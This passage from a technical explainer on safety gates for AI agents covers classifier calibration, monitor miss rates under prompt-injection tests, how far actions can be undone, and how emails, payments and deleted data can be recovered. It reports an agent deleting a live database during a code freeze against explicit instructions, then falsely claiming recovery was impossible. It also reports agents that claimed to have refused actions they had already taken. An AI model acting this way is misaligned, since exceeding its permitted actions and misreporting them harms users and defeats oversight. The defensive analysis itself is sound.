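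Calibration also depends on the share of calls that are wrong. If half the calls in the calibration data were wrong, a score of 0.5 describes an average call. In an office where 2% of calls are wrong, that score should mean a 2% chance of being wrong, so the company has to multiply the odds from every score by 2/98.

### Layered gates

Careful checks are slow, so some gates apply a fast check to every call and reserve the slower one for doubtful cases. In Agent-Sentry, the first layer scores each call, mainly by where its arguments came from. It allows calls that score below 0.33, blocks those at 0.66 or above, and passes the rest to a second layer. The second layer allows a call if its sensitive values, such as account numbers, appeared in earlier harmless runs or come from a trusted source. A language model compares the remaining calls with the user's request.

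Sequeira and colleagues gave attacks and harmless calls equal total weight in training, so even a perfectly calibrated score would give the right probability only in an office where half of all calls are attacks. At a base rate of 2%, their ambiguous range would correspond to probabilities of about 1% to 3.8%. At a base rate of 0.1%, the range would be about 0.05% to 0.2%, and the gate would block many calls that a company should allow.

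The test used 5,380 recorded runs of seven simulated agents, and 2,081 of the runs contained a successful prompt injection. Each round trained the system on four-fifths of the runs and tested it on the rest. The system missed 3.2% of the attacks and stopped 3.6% of the harmless runs. It sent 3.1% of decisions to the language model, which took 1.2 seconds per decision.

The results were much worse on runs from the older benchmarks the researchers had built on, where the system missed 9.1% of attacks and stopped 35.6% of harmless runs. Users in those tasks often tell the agent to take an account number from a file, which makes a harmless payment look like an attack. The abstract reports that the system blocked 94.3% of attacks and allowed 95.1% of harmless runs, but those figures come from a version whose rules the researchers fitted and tested on the same runs. None of these rates covers mistakes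 the agent makes without being attacked. For example, if the office agent forgot the customers who order by telephone, the origin of its arguments would look normal.

PROVISO estimates the value of the proposed action and of an alternative, which may be a refusal or another way of doing the task, and picks the better one. When the alternative is a refusal, the system scores 1 for allowing a safe call or blocking an unsafe one, and 0 for either mistake. Without adjustment, it would therefore block only calls more than 50% likely to be unsafe. That threshold would be far too lenient for the office, where a wrong deletion costs 250 times what a right one brings in.

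Yan and colleagues adjust for this by moving the threshold until it performs well on development data. For tool calls, they block at a score of 0.005. They call this calibration but explain that it sets the balance between the two kinds of mistake and doesn't correct the probabilities, so a score of 0.005 doesn't mean a 0.5% chance that the call is unsafe. On 707 test calls, PROVISO missed 1 of 340 unsafe calls and blocked 5 of 367 safe ones. On add-on packages for agents, it missed 26 of 150 malicious packages and rejected 15 of 1,500 harmless ones. The researchers fitted it separately to each benchmark, using 5,769 labelled examples for the tool calls. A company without thousands of its own labelled calls shouldn't expect the same accuracy.

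*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) checks system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start a process or contact a network. It can therefore stop harm hidden inside a tool call that looks innocent. In one test, a tool described as checking a software patch also tries to delete a password file, and AgentBouncer blocks only the deletion. A fixed list of harmless requests and a record of earlier decisions settle all but 0.03% of requests. A language model decides the rest by judging whether each request is safe and whether the task needs it. It refuses unsafe requests however necessary they seem, and the less necessary a request looks, the more confidence in its safety is required to allow it.

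The researchers combined 85 harmful goals with four ways of attacking a coding agent. Of the 340 attacks, 36 (10.6%) succeeded, compared with 99.4% when nothing supervised the agent. Without an attack, 3.4% of harmless tool calls had a request refused, but only 0.25% failed, because most programs can work around one refused request. Many of the successful attacks consisted of a step that is not clearly harmful by itself, such as reading a sensitive file. The office deletion could pose a similar problem, because if the agent sent it over an ordinary database connection, AgentBouncer could read the database's address but not the command.

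### The error rates of Claude Code's auto mode

The gate in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, also works in layers. Read-only tools and edits inside the user's project skip the classifier. Other calls go to a quick first stage that outputs only yes or no and is biased towards blocking. A second stage reasons at length about the calls the first one flags. Anthropic published the following error rates.

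| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real calls by employees | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can release a flagged call but can't catch one that the first stage allowed, so it reduces false alarms but increases misses. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent to it.

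The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for the office because it comes from real work, but with only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later, so it omits any that nobody noticed. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier and reduced its misses on a set of synthetic attacks from 12% to 7%, but warns against applying that figure to real traffic.

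*Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand summary on besthub.dev, describes a harder test with very different results. Researchers placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side and gave the agent ambiguous instructions. Across all 253 actions, including those that skip the classifier, auto mode missed 81% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 20% of the authorised ones. Among the 160 actions that the classifier checked, it missed 70% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 32% of the authorised ones.

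These miss rates determine how much a clearance should lower p. Suppose the permanent deletion has a 2% chance of being wrong and such a classifier clears it. With Anthropic's rates, p falls to 0.35%, just below the line for allowing. If the true miss rate is 30%, p falls only to 0.61%. With the rates from the harder test, p stays at about 2%, because the classifier clears 70% of wrong actions and 68% of right ones. A company with a sandbox should use it for the deletion in all three cases, but a company without one would have to know which rate applies to vague requests like its own before deciding whether to allow the deletion.

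### How many clean cases are enough

An employee who checks n earlier deletions and finds no errors hasn't shown that p is zero. If each deletion has a chance p of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of finding n right ones in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is close to −3. The company needs about 750 clean cases to show that p is below 0.40%. It needs about 83 to show that p is below 3.6%, the point above which it should block the permanent deletion without a sandbox run. It would need about 9,000 to justify allowing the deletion without using the sandbox.

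This bound helps in judging reports of zero errors. In its default configuration, *Parallax* blocked none of 50 legitimate actions and reports a false alarm rate of 0%, but the true rate could be as high as 6%. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) had no false alarms in 10,000 samples and uses a slightly more cautious formula to give an upper bound of 0.038%.

The bound applies to independent cases, but many tests repeat the same few tasks. *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (2026) reports no unauthorised action in 288 runs of Claude Code, which cover only 24 different tasks. Treating the runs as independent gives an upper bound of about 1%. If an agent that handles a task correctly once nearly always does so again, the effective number of cases is closer to 24 and the bound closer to 12%. The office has the same problem if most of its past deletions used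 the same filter.

The checks must also be reliable. If the employee would notice only half of the wrong deletions, the company needs 1,500 apparently clean cases instead of 750. If one of the checked deletions is wrong, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the company needs nearly 1,200 cases in total to bring it below 0.40%.

Few companies will have 750 bulk deletions to check. A company with fewer can use a range for p and see whether the best decision changes within it. Suppose it has checked 100 deletions and found no errors, so p could be anything up to 3%. That range includes 0.40%, the break-even point between allowing and blocking, so the company can't tell which of the two is better. If it has a sandbox, using it is the best choice unless p is below 0.03%. Below that, allowing the deletion is better, but by $15 at most.

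With 40 clean cases, the range extends to 7.5%, and the choice between sandboxing and blocking depends on where p lies in that range. Sandboxing would lose about $204 on average at the top of the range, while blocking would forgo $185 at the bottom. Checking 43 more deletions would settle the choice if all of them were correct. If the company has to decide now, it can use the average of the plausible values of p, because the expected value of each option depends only on that average. Laplace's rule of succession, (errors + 1)/(n + 2), gives 2.4% for 40 clean cases, so the company should sandbox. The rule initially treats every error rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, which is probably too pessimistic about an agent that a company already trusts with its database.

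## Estimating whether an action can be undone

An error in L, the expected loss from a wrong action, can matter as much as an error in p. L depends largely on whether anyone can reverse the action. For the recoverable deletion, the figure of $3,450 comes from the formula

L = rC + (1 − r)H

where r is the probability that recovery succeeds, C ($1,000) is the cost of a successful recovery, and H ($50,000) is the full harm if it fails. Each percentage point of r changes L by $490.

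If the company has a sandbox, it can choose correctly even when its estimate of r is badly wrong, because L is always between $1,000 and $50,000 here, and a sandbox run is the best option throughout that range at p = 2%. Without a sandbox, the estimate matters much more, because allowing the deletion beats blocking it only if L is below $9,800, which requires r to be above 82%.

For recovery to succeed, someone has to notice the mistake during the undo window, the time in which the action can still be reversed, and the recovery then has to work. So

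r = (chance of noticing in time) × (chance that recovery then works)

The $3,450 figure is based on a 95% chance of noticing in time and a restoration that always works. If restoration worked only 80% of the time, r would fall to 76% and L would rise to $12,760. A company without a sandbox should then block the deletion it would otherwise have allowed.

### Noticing the mistake in time

The simplest model assumes that the chance of noticing a mistake on any given day stays the same, however many days have already passed. The time to notice then follows an exponential distribution:

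Chance of noticing in time = 1 − e^(−w/m)

where w is the length of the undo window and m is the average time to notice. If the company takes 10 days on average to notice that the wrong customers are missing, a 30-day window catches 95% of mistakes. If it takes an hour on average to notice a wrongly sent email, a 30-second window catches only 0.8%. The company notices the email far sooner but is nearly always too late.

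The share of mistakes caught in time depends on the ratio of the undo window to the average time it takes to notice a mistake. To catch 95% of mistakes, the window has to be three times as long as that average, and to catch 99% it has to be 4.6 times as long. Halving the time to notice therefore has the same effect as doubling the window. An automatic check that took 10 seconds on average to spot a wrong email would catch 95% of them within a 30-second window.

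Real delays are often less regular than this. Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter on protecting stored data, states that people detect or report most data problems and account hijackings within 60 days. The hardest of 19 recovery efforts that Google studied involved slow deletion or corruption that people discovered weeks or months after the faulty software went into use.

The office could have a similar group of slow cases. Suppose a fifth of wrong deletions affect only customers who order rarely, and the company takes 180 days on average to notice these but still notices the rest in 10 days. The company would then notice 79% of mistakes within the 30-day window instead of 95%, and L would rise to about $11,200. An estimate based only on mistakes that customers complained about quickly would miss this increase.

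In 2012, a redesigned Google Music program for clearing out deleted songs began removing songs that users still wanted. The program first ran on 6 February. On 6 March a user reported skipped tracks, and on 8 March engineers found that about 600,000 tracks were affected. A 30-day undo window on the first day's deletions would have closed on 7 March. Backup tapes held only 436,223 of the tracks, or about 73%, and restoring those took nearly a week. Google replaced most of the others with the music store's own copies, then had users' devices upload the rest again.

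The company also shouldn't rely on the agent to report its own mistakes, since some agents in *AgentAbstain* claimed to have refused an action they had already carried out.

Discovering a mistake late can be expensive even within the window. The mistakes that the office catches within 30 days last about 8 days on average. If the missing records cost the office $100 a day in lost orders, that delay adds about $840 to C and raises L to about $4,250.

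### What exact restoration requires

An undo command doesn't guarantee that anyone can restore the earlier state. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set out three requirements for exact restoration:

- There is a complete record of the earlier state, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
- Whoever is acting can already write that state back without another person's help.
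- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log that lists every deleted record in full meets only the first requirement if nobody has permission to write the records back. Replication, which keeps several synchronised copies of a database, may not meet even that requirement, because Google warns that a mistaken deletion usually reaches every copy before anyone can isolate the problem. The requirement about outsiders rules out exact restoration for most messages, because deleting an email from a server doesn't remove what the recipient learned from it.

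Waghmare and Sufi use these requirements to sort tool calls into five classes, each with a suggested policy for the gate. The table includes illustrative examples.

| Class | What recovery involves | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing to recover | Act | Reading a customer record |
| R1, restorable | Exact restoration | Act, then notify | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
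| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable state at a limited cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | Making a booking that has a fixed cancellation fee |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | Changing who has access to a system |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or compensate for the effect | Never act without authorisation | Sending confidential data to an outsider |

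A call belongs to the highest class of any of its effects, so the same tool can fall into different classes depending on its arguments. A call the software doesn't recognise counts as R4. A company can lower a call's class by saving the earlier state first, but the gate has to confirm the copy before the call runs. Saving a copy never lowers the class of a disclosure.

The classes don't give a value for r. The office's recoverable deletion would be R3 if an employee had to restore the records, even though r is 95%. The classes also don't reflect whether anyone will notice the mistake in time or, as Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge, the size of the harm. A birthday greeting sent to the wrong customer is as irreversible as a leaked contract, but its H is close to zero. The classes are most useful for identifying why a recovery might fail, which the company can then use to estimate a probability.

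### How far people agree on the classes

Waghmare and Sufi, with help from AI, rated 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They put 333 in R0, the class for tools that change nothing. Of the other 203, they rated 115 (57%) irreversible and only 31 exactly restorable. They rated each tool by its broadest possible effect, so irreversible calls may make up a smaller share of everyday use.

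Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools and settled on a class for 148 of them. Only 75 of these ratings matched the original ones, while 67 were higher, meaning harder to undo, and 6 were lower. The biggest disagreement was over R1, where Sufi kept one of the 31 tools and moved the other 30 to higher classes. These differences are not a measured error rate, because Sufi is one of the two authors and reviewed 139 of the tools by approving an AI's proposals in batches. Even so, they show how much a rating depends on assumptions, such as whether an outsider might see the change and who can reverse it.

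The tools' own labels are no safer to rely on. Under the protocol, a developer can label a tool as read-only, destructive or able to reach outside systems. Waghmare and Sufi translated these labels into their classes for the 481 tools they could compare, and the labels gave a higher class than their own ratings for 85 tools and a lower one for 33. Some of these differences are unavoidable because no combination of labels can express compensation. But ten tools they rated irreversible were labelled read-only. A gate that relied on the labels would run 20 tools without asking, even though Waghmare and Sufi's ratings would require approval.

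To see how often such a gate would interrupt an agent, they replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from two benchmarks. The gate they tested also tracks what the agent has read. Once the agent has read any data, a call that could send data outside counts as R4 unless every destination is on an approved list.

In 29 of the runs, Waghmare and Sufi could link a successful attack to a particular call. Their gate would have required approval for that call in all 29 runs, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on whether a call reads or writes. When the researchers treated visits to web pages as ordinary reading instead of possible leaks, the gate's total also fell to 18.

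Across 1,209 harmless runs, the gate would have asked for approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times a run, which is nine more requests than under the simpler rule. Because nobody answered the requests, the replay can't show how many attacks the gate would have prevented. Users who approve nearly every prompt would probably have let some attacks through.

### Restoring the past without erasing later work

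Even a successful restoration can do harm if other people have kept working since the mistake. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a text file and someone else then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original file but erased the later change in all four versions of the test.

Two safer methods preserved the later work. One did not restore a file that had changed since the agent's edit, and left a person to decide what to do. The other compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, then removed only the agent's edit. If a later edit had affected the same line, this method also left the decision to a person.

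They found the same problem in other software. When they deleted a database table that the agent had created, the database looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, but they had also destroyed a row that someone had added to the table later. In Git, which programmers use to track versions of their code, undoing the most recent change removed a colleague's later work from the history and left the agent's mistake in place.

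If the office restored its whole customer database from a backup made before the deletion, it would lose every order placed since the backup. Restoring only the 12,000 deleted records would avoid most of that damage, but some of those customers might have registered again in the meantime, and an employee would have to merge the duplicates. That work belongs in C. If nobody can separate the agent's changes from later ones, the company should count the recovery as a failure when it estimates r.

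### Compensation

When the earlier state cannot be restored exactly, compensation may still be possible, meaning a later action that offsets the harm, such as a refund. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of a cancellation message sent after a mistaken notification. The recipient has still read the notification but now knows to ignore it.

The idea comes from database research. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) addresses long transactions that delay shorter ones. It proposes dividing a long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga, and letting other users' transactions run in between. The database system guarantees that either the whole sequence finishes or compensating transactions amend whatever part has run.

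Suppose an agent books a flight and a hotel, then finds that no hire car is available. In a saga, it would cancel both bookings. But the hotel may already have turned away another guest, and cancelling won't bring that guest back. Other people can act on each step as soon as it takes effect, so a saga can amend its earlier steps but may not erase all their effects.

If the company uses compensation in the formula for L, it has to include in C any harm that the compensation leaves behind. For example, if correcting a wrong price list takes $20 of staff time but the company still honours $500 of discounts, C is $520. If the remaining harm has no known limit, the company should treat the recovery as failed and use H. This applies to a leaked medical record, because an apology doesn't limit the harm the leak might cause.

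Before rolling back a task, the system in *Task-State Governance* shows the user a preview that lists the steps it would restore and marks the effects it can't compensate for automatically. An interface that offers to undo everything can easily hide this difference.

### Searching for an undo before acting

A gate can check whether a tool call can be undone before allowing it to run. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) does this using a hand-written description of each tool. The description records whether another tool exactly reverses the call, whether the same tool can reverse it under certain conditions, or whether another tool compensates for it with some loss. It also identifies calls that permanently use something up or have an effect outside the system.

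For each proposed call, the gate searches these descriptions for an inverse sequence, a series of steps that would reverse the call. Each step gets a score from 0 to 1. An exact inverse keeps the weight that the author of the description gave it, usually 1. Compensation scores less:

Score of a compensating step = weight × (1 − loss)

Irreversible effects score zero. A sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and the gate vetoes the call if that score is below 0.80 or if it can't find a complete sequence. The gate did approve some compensating sequences, which scored 0.81 or 0.855.

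These scores are not probabilities of recovery, and using the weakest step to estimate the whole recovery can make a long one look safer than it is. Suppose restoring the office records takes three steps, each with an independent 90% chance of working. All three succeed only 73% of the time. With a 95% chance of noticing in time, L is about $16,000, but a company that used the weakest step's 90% would get about $8,100. Without a sandbox, the company would then allow a deletion it should block.

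Kang and colleagues tested the gate with six models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. The gate raised the average task reward in only 8 of the 18 pairs of model and domain. On the airline tasks, it raised the reward for four models by 0.11 to 0.18 points, where the maximum is 1. On the retail tasks, it often lowered the reward, for one model from 0.46 to 0.21.

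In retail, the gate most often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers can legitimately request. These actions had no acceptable inverse, so the gate blocked them however likely they were to be right. The weakness is using reversibility as the whole decision rule. An irreversible action with a tiny p can be well worth allowing, which the threshold B/(B + L) takes into account but a fixed limit on reversibility does not.

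The search may have contributed little even to the airline gains, which may have come mainly from the gate stopping weak models from acting at all. In a further test with one model, Kang and colleagues let the gate recognise only exact inverses. The airline tools have none, so the gate vetoed almost every call that would have changed something. The reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version.

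Task reward also doesn't measure prevented harm. Nobody checked which of the 1,745 blocked decisions would have been harmful, and the gate never tested an inverse sequence by running it. A company could still use the search to produce a recovery plan for a person to test.

### The reversibility of a whole task

An agent usually makes many calls during a task, and one call can make another impossible to undo. If the office agent deletes the records and then empties the store that holds deleted records for 30 days, the first deletion becomes permanent too. The company therefore has to consider the whole sequence of calls as well as each one.

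Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, propose a measure for this called the reversibility ratio. They sort a task's tools into those that only read, those with an exact inverse, those that allow compensation and those that are irreversible. The ratio is

ρ = (tools that only read or have an exact inverse) / (all tools available for the task)

They argue that a better planner can't make up for a low ratio. If a user changes the instructions after the agent has sent an email, the agent has to correct it, however well it plans. If the agent has made an irreversible payment that conflicts with the new instructions, it can no longer satisfy them fully. These results follow directly from the definitions of the classes, but they mean that the company can reduce these problems only by changing the tools or by putting the irreversible steps later in the task.

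Zhai and colleagues tested the idea on simulated tasks such as planning an event. They changed the user's instructions just after the agent took the first step that it could not exactly undo. Their method goes back to the earliest step that conflicts with the new instructions, compensates for it and replans from there.

With DeepSeek-V3 as the agent, the quality of the results, scored from 1 to 5, fell from 3.70 at a ratio of 1.0 to 2.92 at a ratio of 0.25. Some of the decline had a cause other than hard-to-undo steps, because the score also fell, from 3.89 to 3.36, for an agent that knew the new instructions from the start and so had nothing to undo. The gap between the two agents was 0.19 at a ratio of 1.0 and 0.44 to 0.77 at the lower ratios.

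By going back only as far as necessary, the method discarded 0.78 completed steps per run across all the ratios, compared with 11.41 for an agent that started again from the beginning. Quality was about the same for both.

The ratio is limited as a measure of risk because it counts tools and ignores what each one can do. An agent with nine tools for reading records and one for deleting them permanently has a ratio of 0.9, yet the deletion tool can cause the whole $50,000 loss. A gate can use the ratio as a rough warning that a task may be hard to correct halfway through, but it still needs an estimate of L for the calls that matter.

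Claims that an agent supports "rollback" also need care, because the word covers several abilities. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between reverting an agent's stored memory, compensating for a half-finished task and undoing an effect in the outside world, such as a payment. If an agent deletes records and then reverts its memory, it may have forgotten the deletion while the records are still missing. Only 27 of the 435 works surveyed in the paper offered any of these abilities. Undoing outside effects was the rarest, and the benchmarks the paper examined for agents acting on realistic systems don't score it.

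### Rating a new tool

A company that gives its agent a new tool can estimate L in five steps.

1. List everything the call changes, including notifications, automatic jobs that it triggers and copies in other systems. Rate the call with its actual arguments, since a tool that deletes one test record can also delete 12,000 real ones.
2. Check the three requirements for exact restoration. If the call fails any of them, look for a compensating action and estimate the harm it would leave behind. If there is none, set r to zero.
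3. Find the length of the undo window and compare it with how long the company took to notice similar mistakes. Include the ones that came to light only by accident.
4. Run a recovery drill. Make the call on a copy of the system, add some legitimate later changes, and recover using only the backups and permissions that would be available in a real emergency. Check that the mistake is gone and that the later changes are still there, and record the cost.
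5. Work out r and L from the results, and repeat the drill whenever the tool, the backups or the permissions change.

A drill is necessary because backups can fail without anyone noticing. Google advises its teams to test the entire recovery process and to automate the test so it runs continuously. In its own drills, Google has found empty or incomplete backups, too little computing capacity to restore them, and recoveries that depended on an outside storage site that wasn't always open. When Gmail lost a significant amount of user data in 2011, engineers who had rehearsed the recovery many times could estimate how long it would take, and they restored more than 99% of the data within that time.

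Drills also have to match the conditions of real use. In tests by Waghmare and Sufi, reopening a closed browser tab recovered unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. When the text was in a rich-text editor, all three browsers lost it.

A few successful drills leave r quite uncertain. After ten in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, by the same reasoning that gives an upper bound on p. L could then be as high as $15,500, so a company without a sandbox couldn't be confident that allowing the deletion was better than blocking it. It would need 21 successful drills in a row to bring the upper bound on L below $9,800. The drills would also have to differ enough that they wouldn't all miss the same hidden fault.

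## What can be recovered after sends, payments and deletions

Mail providers, banks and storage services, rather than the company, set most of the rules on how long an action stays reversible and who may reverse it. Some rules give a right to reverse the action even if the other side objects, while others only let the company ask for a reversal, which the recipient can refuse. A company that mistakes a right to ask for a right to reverse will overestimate its chance of recovery, r, and so underestimate L.

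### Emails and public posts

Gmail's Undo Send delays each message, so nobody receives an email that the sender cancels in time. Google's *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds* lists delays of 5, 10, 20 and 30 seconds, which cause almost no inconvenience. After the delay, the sender has no other way to recall the message, according to the University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send*. The undo button is part of Gmail's own interface, so if an agent sends mail through a program, the company should test whether the same delay applies.

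Exchange Online, the mail service in Microsoft 365, can recall a message after delivery. According to Microsoft's *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall*, the service deletes the message from recipients' mailboxes even if they have read it, unless an administrator has limited recall to unread mail. It keeps trying for up to 24 hours. By default, messages up to 365 days old can be recalled, according to Microsoft's *Exchange Online Message Recall Updates* (2024), and an administrator can set this limit anywhere from 5 minutes to 10 years. The service does not notify recipients of a recall by default.

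Recalling an email does not delete every copy. Recall can remove a message that a mailbox forwarded automatically within the organisation, but not one that the recipient forwarded by hand or through an inbox rule, or one forwarded outside the organisation. If the organisation has put a mailbox on legal hold, the recalled message still turns up in legal searches.

Until August 2026, message recall in Exchange Online worked only within the sender's organisation. Microsoft's *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online* (2026) describes a feature that extends recall to other organisations that use Microsoft 365, but it is off by default. The recall fails unless the recipient's organisation has already turned the feature on and added the sender's organisation to a list.

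A gate can set r based on the addresses in a tool call. If the agent sends a price list to the wrong department, the company has a fair chance of removing it. If the list goes to a customer, the chance is close to zero unless the customer's organisation has agreed to recalls.

The company should count a recall as a full recovery only if it happens before anyone opens the message, because a recall can't make readers forget what they learned. A later recall can still prevent further forwarding, but the remaining harm belongs in C, the cost of recovery. That harm is slight if the message gave a wrong meeting time, but it is nearly all of H if the agent emailed a rival the company's bid for a contract.

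Deleting a public post may not remove every copy of it. According to X's *How to delete a Post*, account owners can delete their own posts at any time, which also removes simple reposts and takes the post out of X's search results. Posts stay up if other people copied the text or added their own comment, and X can't remove copies held by search engines or other websites. X also has no bulk deletion, so if an agent published 300 wrong posts, someone would have to delete each one by hand.

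### Cards, bank transfers and cryptocurrency

When an agent pays by card, the buyer's bank first authorises the payment and sets the money aside. The merchant collects it later, often at the end of the day or when the goods ship. Until then, the merchant can void the sale so that the buyer isn't charged, although the bank may take a few days to release the money. After collection, the merchant can give a refund. The buyer usually has to ask for a void or refund, and the merchant can refuse unless its terms or a consumer law give the buyer a right to return the goods.

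In a chargeback, the buyer's bank takes the money back through the card network without needing the merchant's agreement, though the merchant can contest this with evidence. Visa and Mastercard allow 120 days for most kinds of dispute. The buyer needs recognised grounds, such as fraud, a duplicate charge or goods that never arrived. If an agent ordered the wrong printer and the shop delivered what was ordered, the company probably has no grounds.

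The ACH network carries ordinary bank transfers in the United States, including payroll and many supplier payments. Nacha, which writes the network's rules, lets a sender reverse a transfer within five banking days of settlement, but only if it was a duplicate, went to the wrong recipient, or had the wrong amount or date. A sender can't reverse a payment because they regret a purchase. The recipient doesn't have to consent, but the reversal can still fail if they have emptied or closed the account.

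Wires offer less protection. Under US commercial law, a sender can cancel a wire until the receiving bank accepts it, and after that the bank has to agree. Banks process wires quickly, so the company usually has to ask for the money back. FedNow, the Federal Reserve's instant payment service, moves money within seconds at any hour, and the payment is final. The sender's bank can formally request the money back, but the recipient's bank may refuse.

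With Bitcoin and similar cryptocurrencies, no operator can reverse a confirmed transfer. Only whoever controls the receiving address can send the money back. The companies that issue some dollar-linked tokens can freeze them, which may stop a thief from spending the money but doesn't return it to the sender.

In the United Kingdom, some fraud victims have a right to compensation even when nobody can recover the payment. In authorised push payment fraud, a criminal tricks someone into sending money, for example by posing as a supplier. Since October 2024, payment firms have had to reimburse consumers, very small businesses and charities up to £85,000 per claim, normally within five business days. Victims have 13 months to claim, and the firm may deduct up to £100. The sending and receiving firms split the cost. The scheme doesn't cover payments sent to the wrong account by mistake or disputes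 with genuine suppliers, so it would not cover most of an agent's own mistakes. Its rules also assume that the fraudster deceived a person, and it is unclear how they would apply if only the agent was deceived.

When the company can only ask for its money back, r depends mainly on who received it. Suppose an agent pays a supplier's $10,000 invoice twice by instant transfer. The supplier wants to keep the company's business, so it returns the money 95% of the time, and each successful request costs $50 in staff time. L is then about $550. If the second payment went to a fraudster instead, and the company recovers the money only 5% of the time, L is about $9,500. A gate based only on the amount and payment method would treat the two payments alike. The gate should be much stricter about a first payment to a new account than about another payment to a known supplier.

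### Payment schemes for agents

In 2025, card networks and technology companies launched several payment schemes for agents. As launched, these schemes mostly limited what an agent could spend and recorded what the user had approved. They did not create a general right to reverse an agent's mistaken purchase.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses mandates, which are records that the user signs cryptographically. The user signs for the exact basket and price if present at the purchase, or signs conditions beforehand, such as a maximum price, if the agent will buy later. In the Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, the agent passes the merchant a token in place of a card number. The token works only for that merchant, up to a set amount and until a set time. The merchant remains the seller and handles returns and refunds as it would for any other order. Visa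 Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay also replace the card number with a token, which they tie to a particular agent, and they let users limit that agent's spending.

A spending limit reduces H, because an agent with a $200 token can't spend more than $200 with it, however badly it misunderstands the task. The limit leaves p and r unchanged, so it helps most against rare, large mistakes.

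A mandate mostly affects who bears the loss. Disputes still go through the existing card rules, with the mandate as evidence. If an agent spends $900 when the user signed for at most $200, the mandate supports the user. But it supports the merchant if the agent buys the wrong printer for $150, because the purchase met the conditions, and the user then has to ask for a refund. An agent's honest mistakes will often be like the printer purchase, since an agent can misread what the user wants and still stay within a price limit.

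### Deleted data

Storage services can keep deleted data in several ways. A trash folder holds deleted items until a deadline. Soft deletion marks data as deleted but leaves it in place for a time. Versioning keeps the earlier version of a file whenever someone changes it. A snapshot records a whole disk or database at one moment. A backup is a separate copy, which should be stored where a failure of the original can't affect it.

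Deleted Gmail messages stay in the trash for 30 days, and the user can restore them without help. Administrators of business accounts then have another 25 days to recover them, according to Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email*, after which the messages are permanently lost. The user may have less than 30 days, because emptying the trash by hand deletes its contents permanently, as Google's *Gmail messages are missing* explains. An agent that can move mail to the trash may also be able to empty it. Discarding a draft cannot be undone.

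The undo window for a database is often shorter than users might expect. Replit, a service for building apps with an AI agent, lets customers restore a live database to any second in the past 7 days by default. Customers on its more expensive plans can choose 28 days and pay for the extra storage. Suppose the office kept its customer records there, took 10 days on average to notice a wrong deletion, and could restore the records for $1,000. By the earlier exponential model, the office would notice only 50% of mistakes within a 7-day window, and L would be about $25,300. It would notice 94% within a 28-day window, and L would be about $4,000. If the office had no sandbox, it should block the deletion with the 7-day window and allow it with the 28-day window.

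Besides taking staff time, restoring data can erase newer data. Replit's recovery replaces the live data with an older version, so orders placed since that version disappear unless someone saves them first. Customers can then go back to a still earlier moment but can't go forward. Railway, which hosts applications and databases, is more cautious. When a customer restores a backup of a volume (a storage disk), Railway attaches the restored copy as a new volume, keeps the old one, and waits for the customer to approve the change. However, restoring a backup removes any newer backups.

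A backup adds little to r if the credential that can delete the data can also delete the backup. Suppose a company has restored its database after 99% of disk failures. That rate doesn't apply when an agent deletes the disk and its backups with the same call. In that case, r is zero unless another copy exists.

The same problem arises when a credential can change the backup settings. Replit's customers can shorten the recovery window or turn it off, so an agent with that access could remove the company's protection without changing any records. The company should consider every credential the agent could find on its computer, as well as the ones it is supposed to use.

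### Replit, July 2025

In July 2025, SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was building an app with Replit's agent. On the ninth day, the agent deleted the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. SaaStr had declared a code freeze and told the agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to make changes. By SaaStr's account, the agent ran the destructive commands after its queries came back empty.

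The agent then falsely claimed that it had destroyed every version of the database and that recovery was impossible. Jason Lemkin, SaaStr's founder, tried Replit's rollback anyway and reported that it had worked, in posts reproduced by LatestLY. Fortune (2025) also reports that Lemkin recovered the data by hand. SaaStr got its records back but lost time and much of its trust in the agent. If Lemkin had believed the agent, the data could have been lost permanently, because recovery is possible only for a limited time.

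A separate development database would have changed the outcome most. SaaStr had not realised that the agent's test environment and the live app shared one database, so every experiment ran on real records. With two databases, the same commands would have destroyed only test data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced this separation within days. The agent's sessions now connect to the development database.

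Rehearsing the commands on a copy would probably have worked too, since counting the records before and after would have shown that more than a thousand executives' records disappeared during a freeze. Read-only access to the live database would have made the rehearsal unnecessary. More instructions would probably not have helped, since the agent had already ignored eleven. A longer undo window would have made no difference, because the existing one was long enough.

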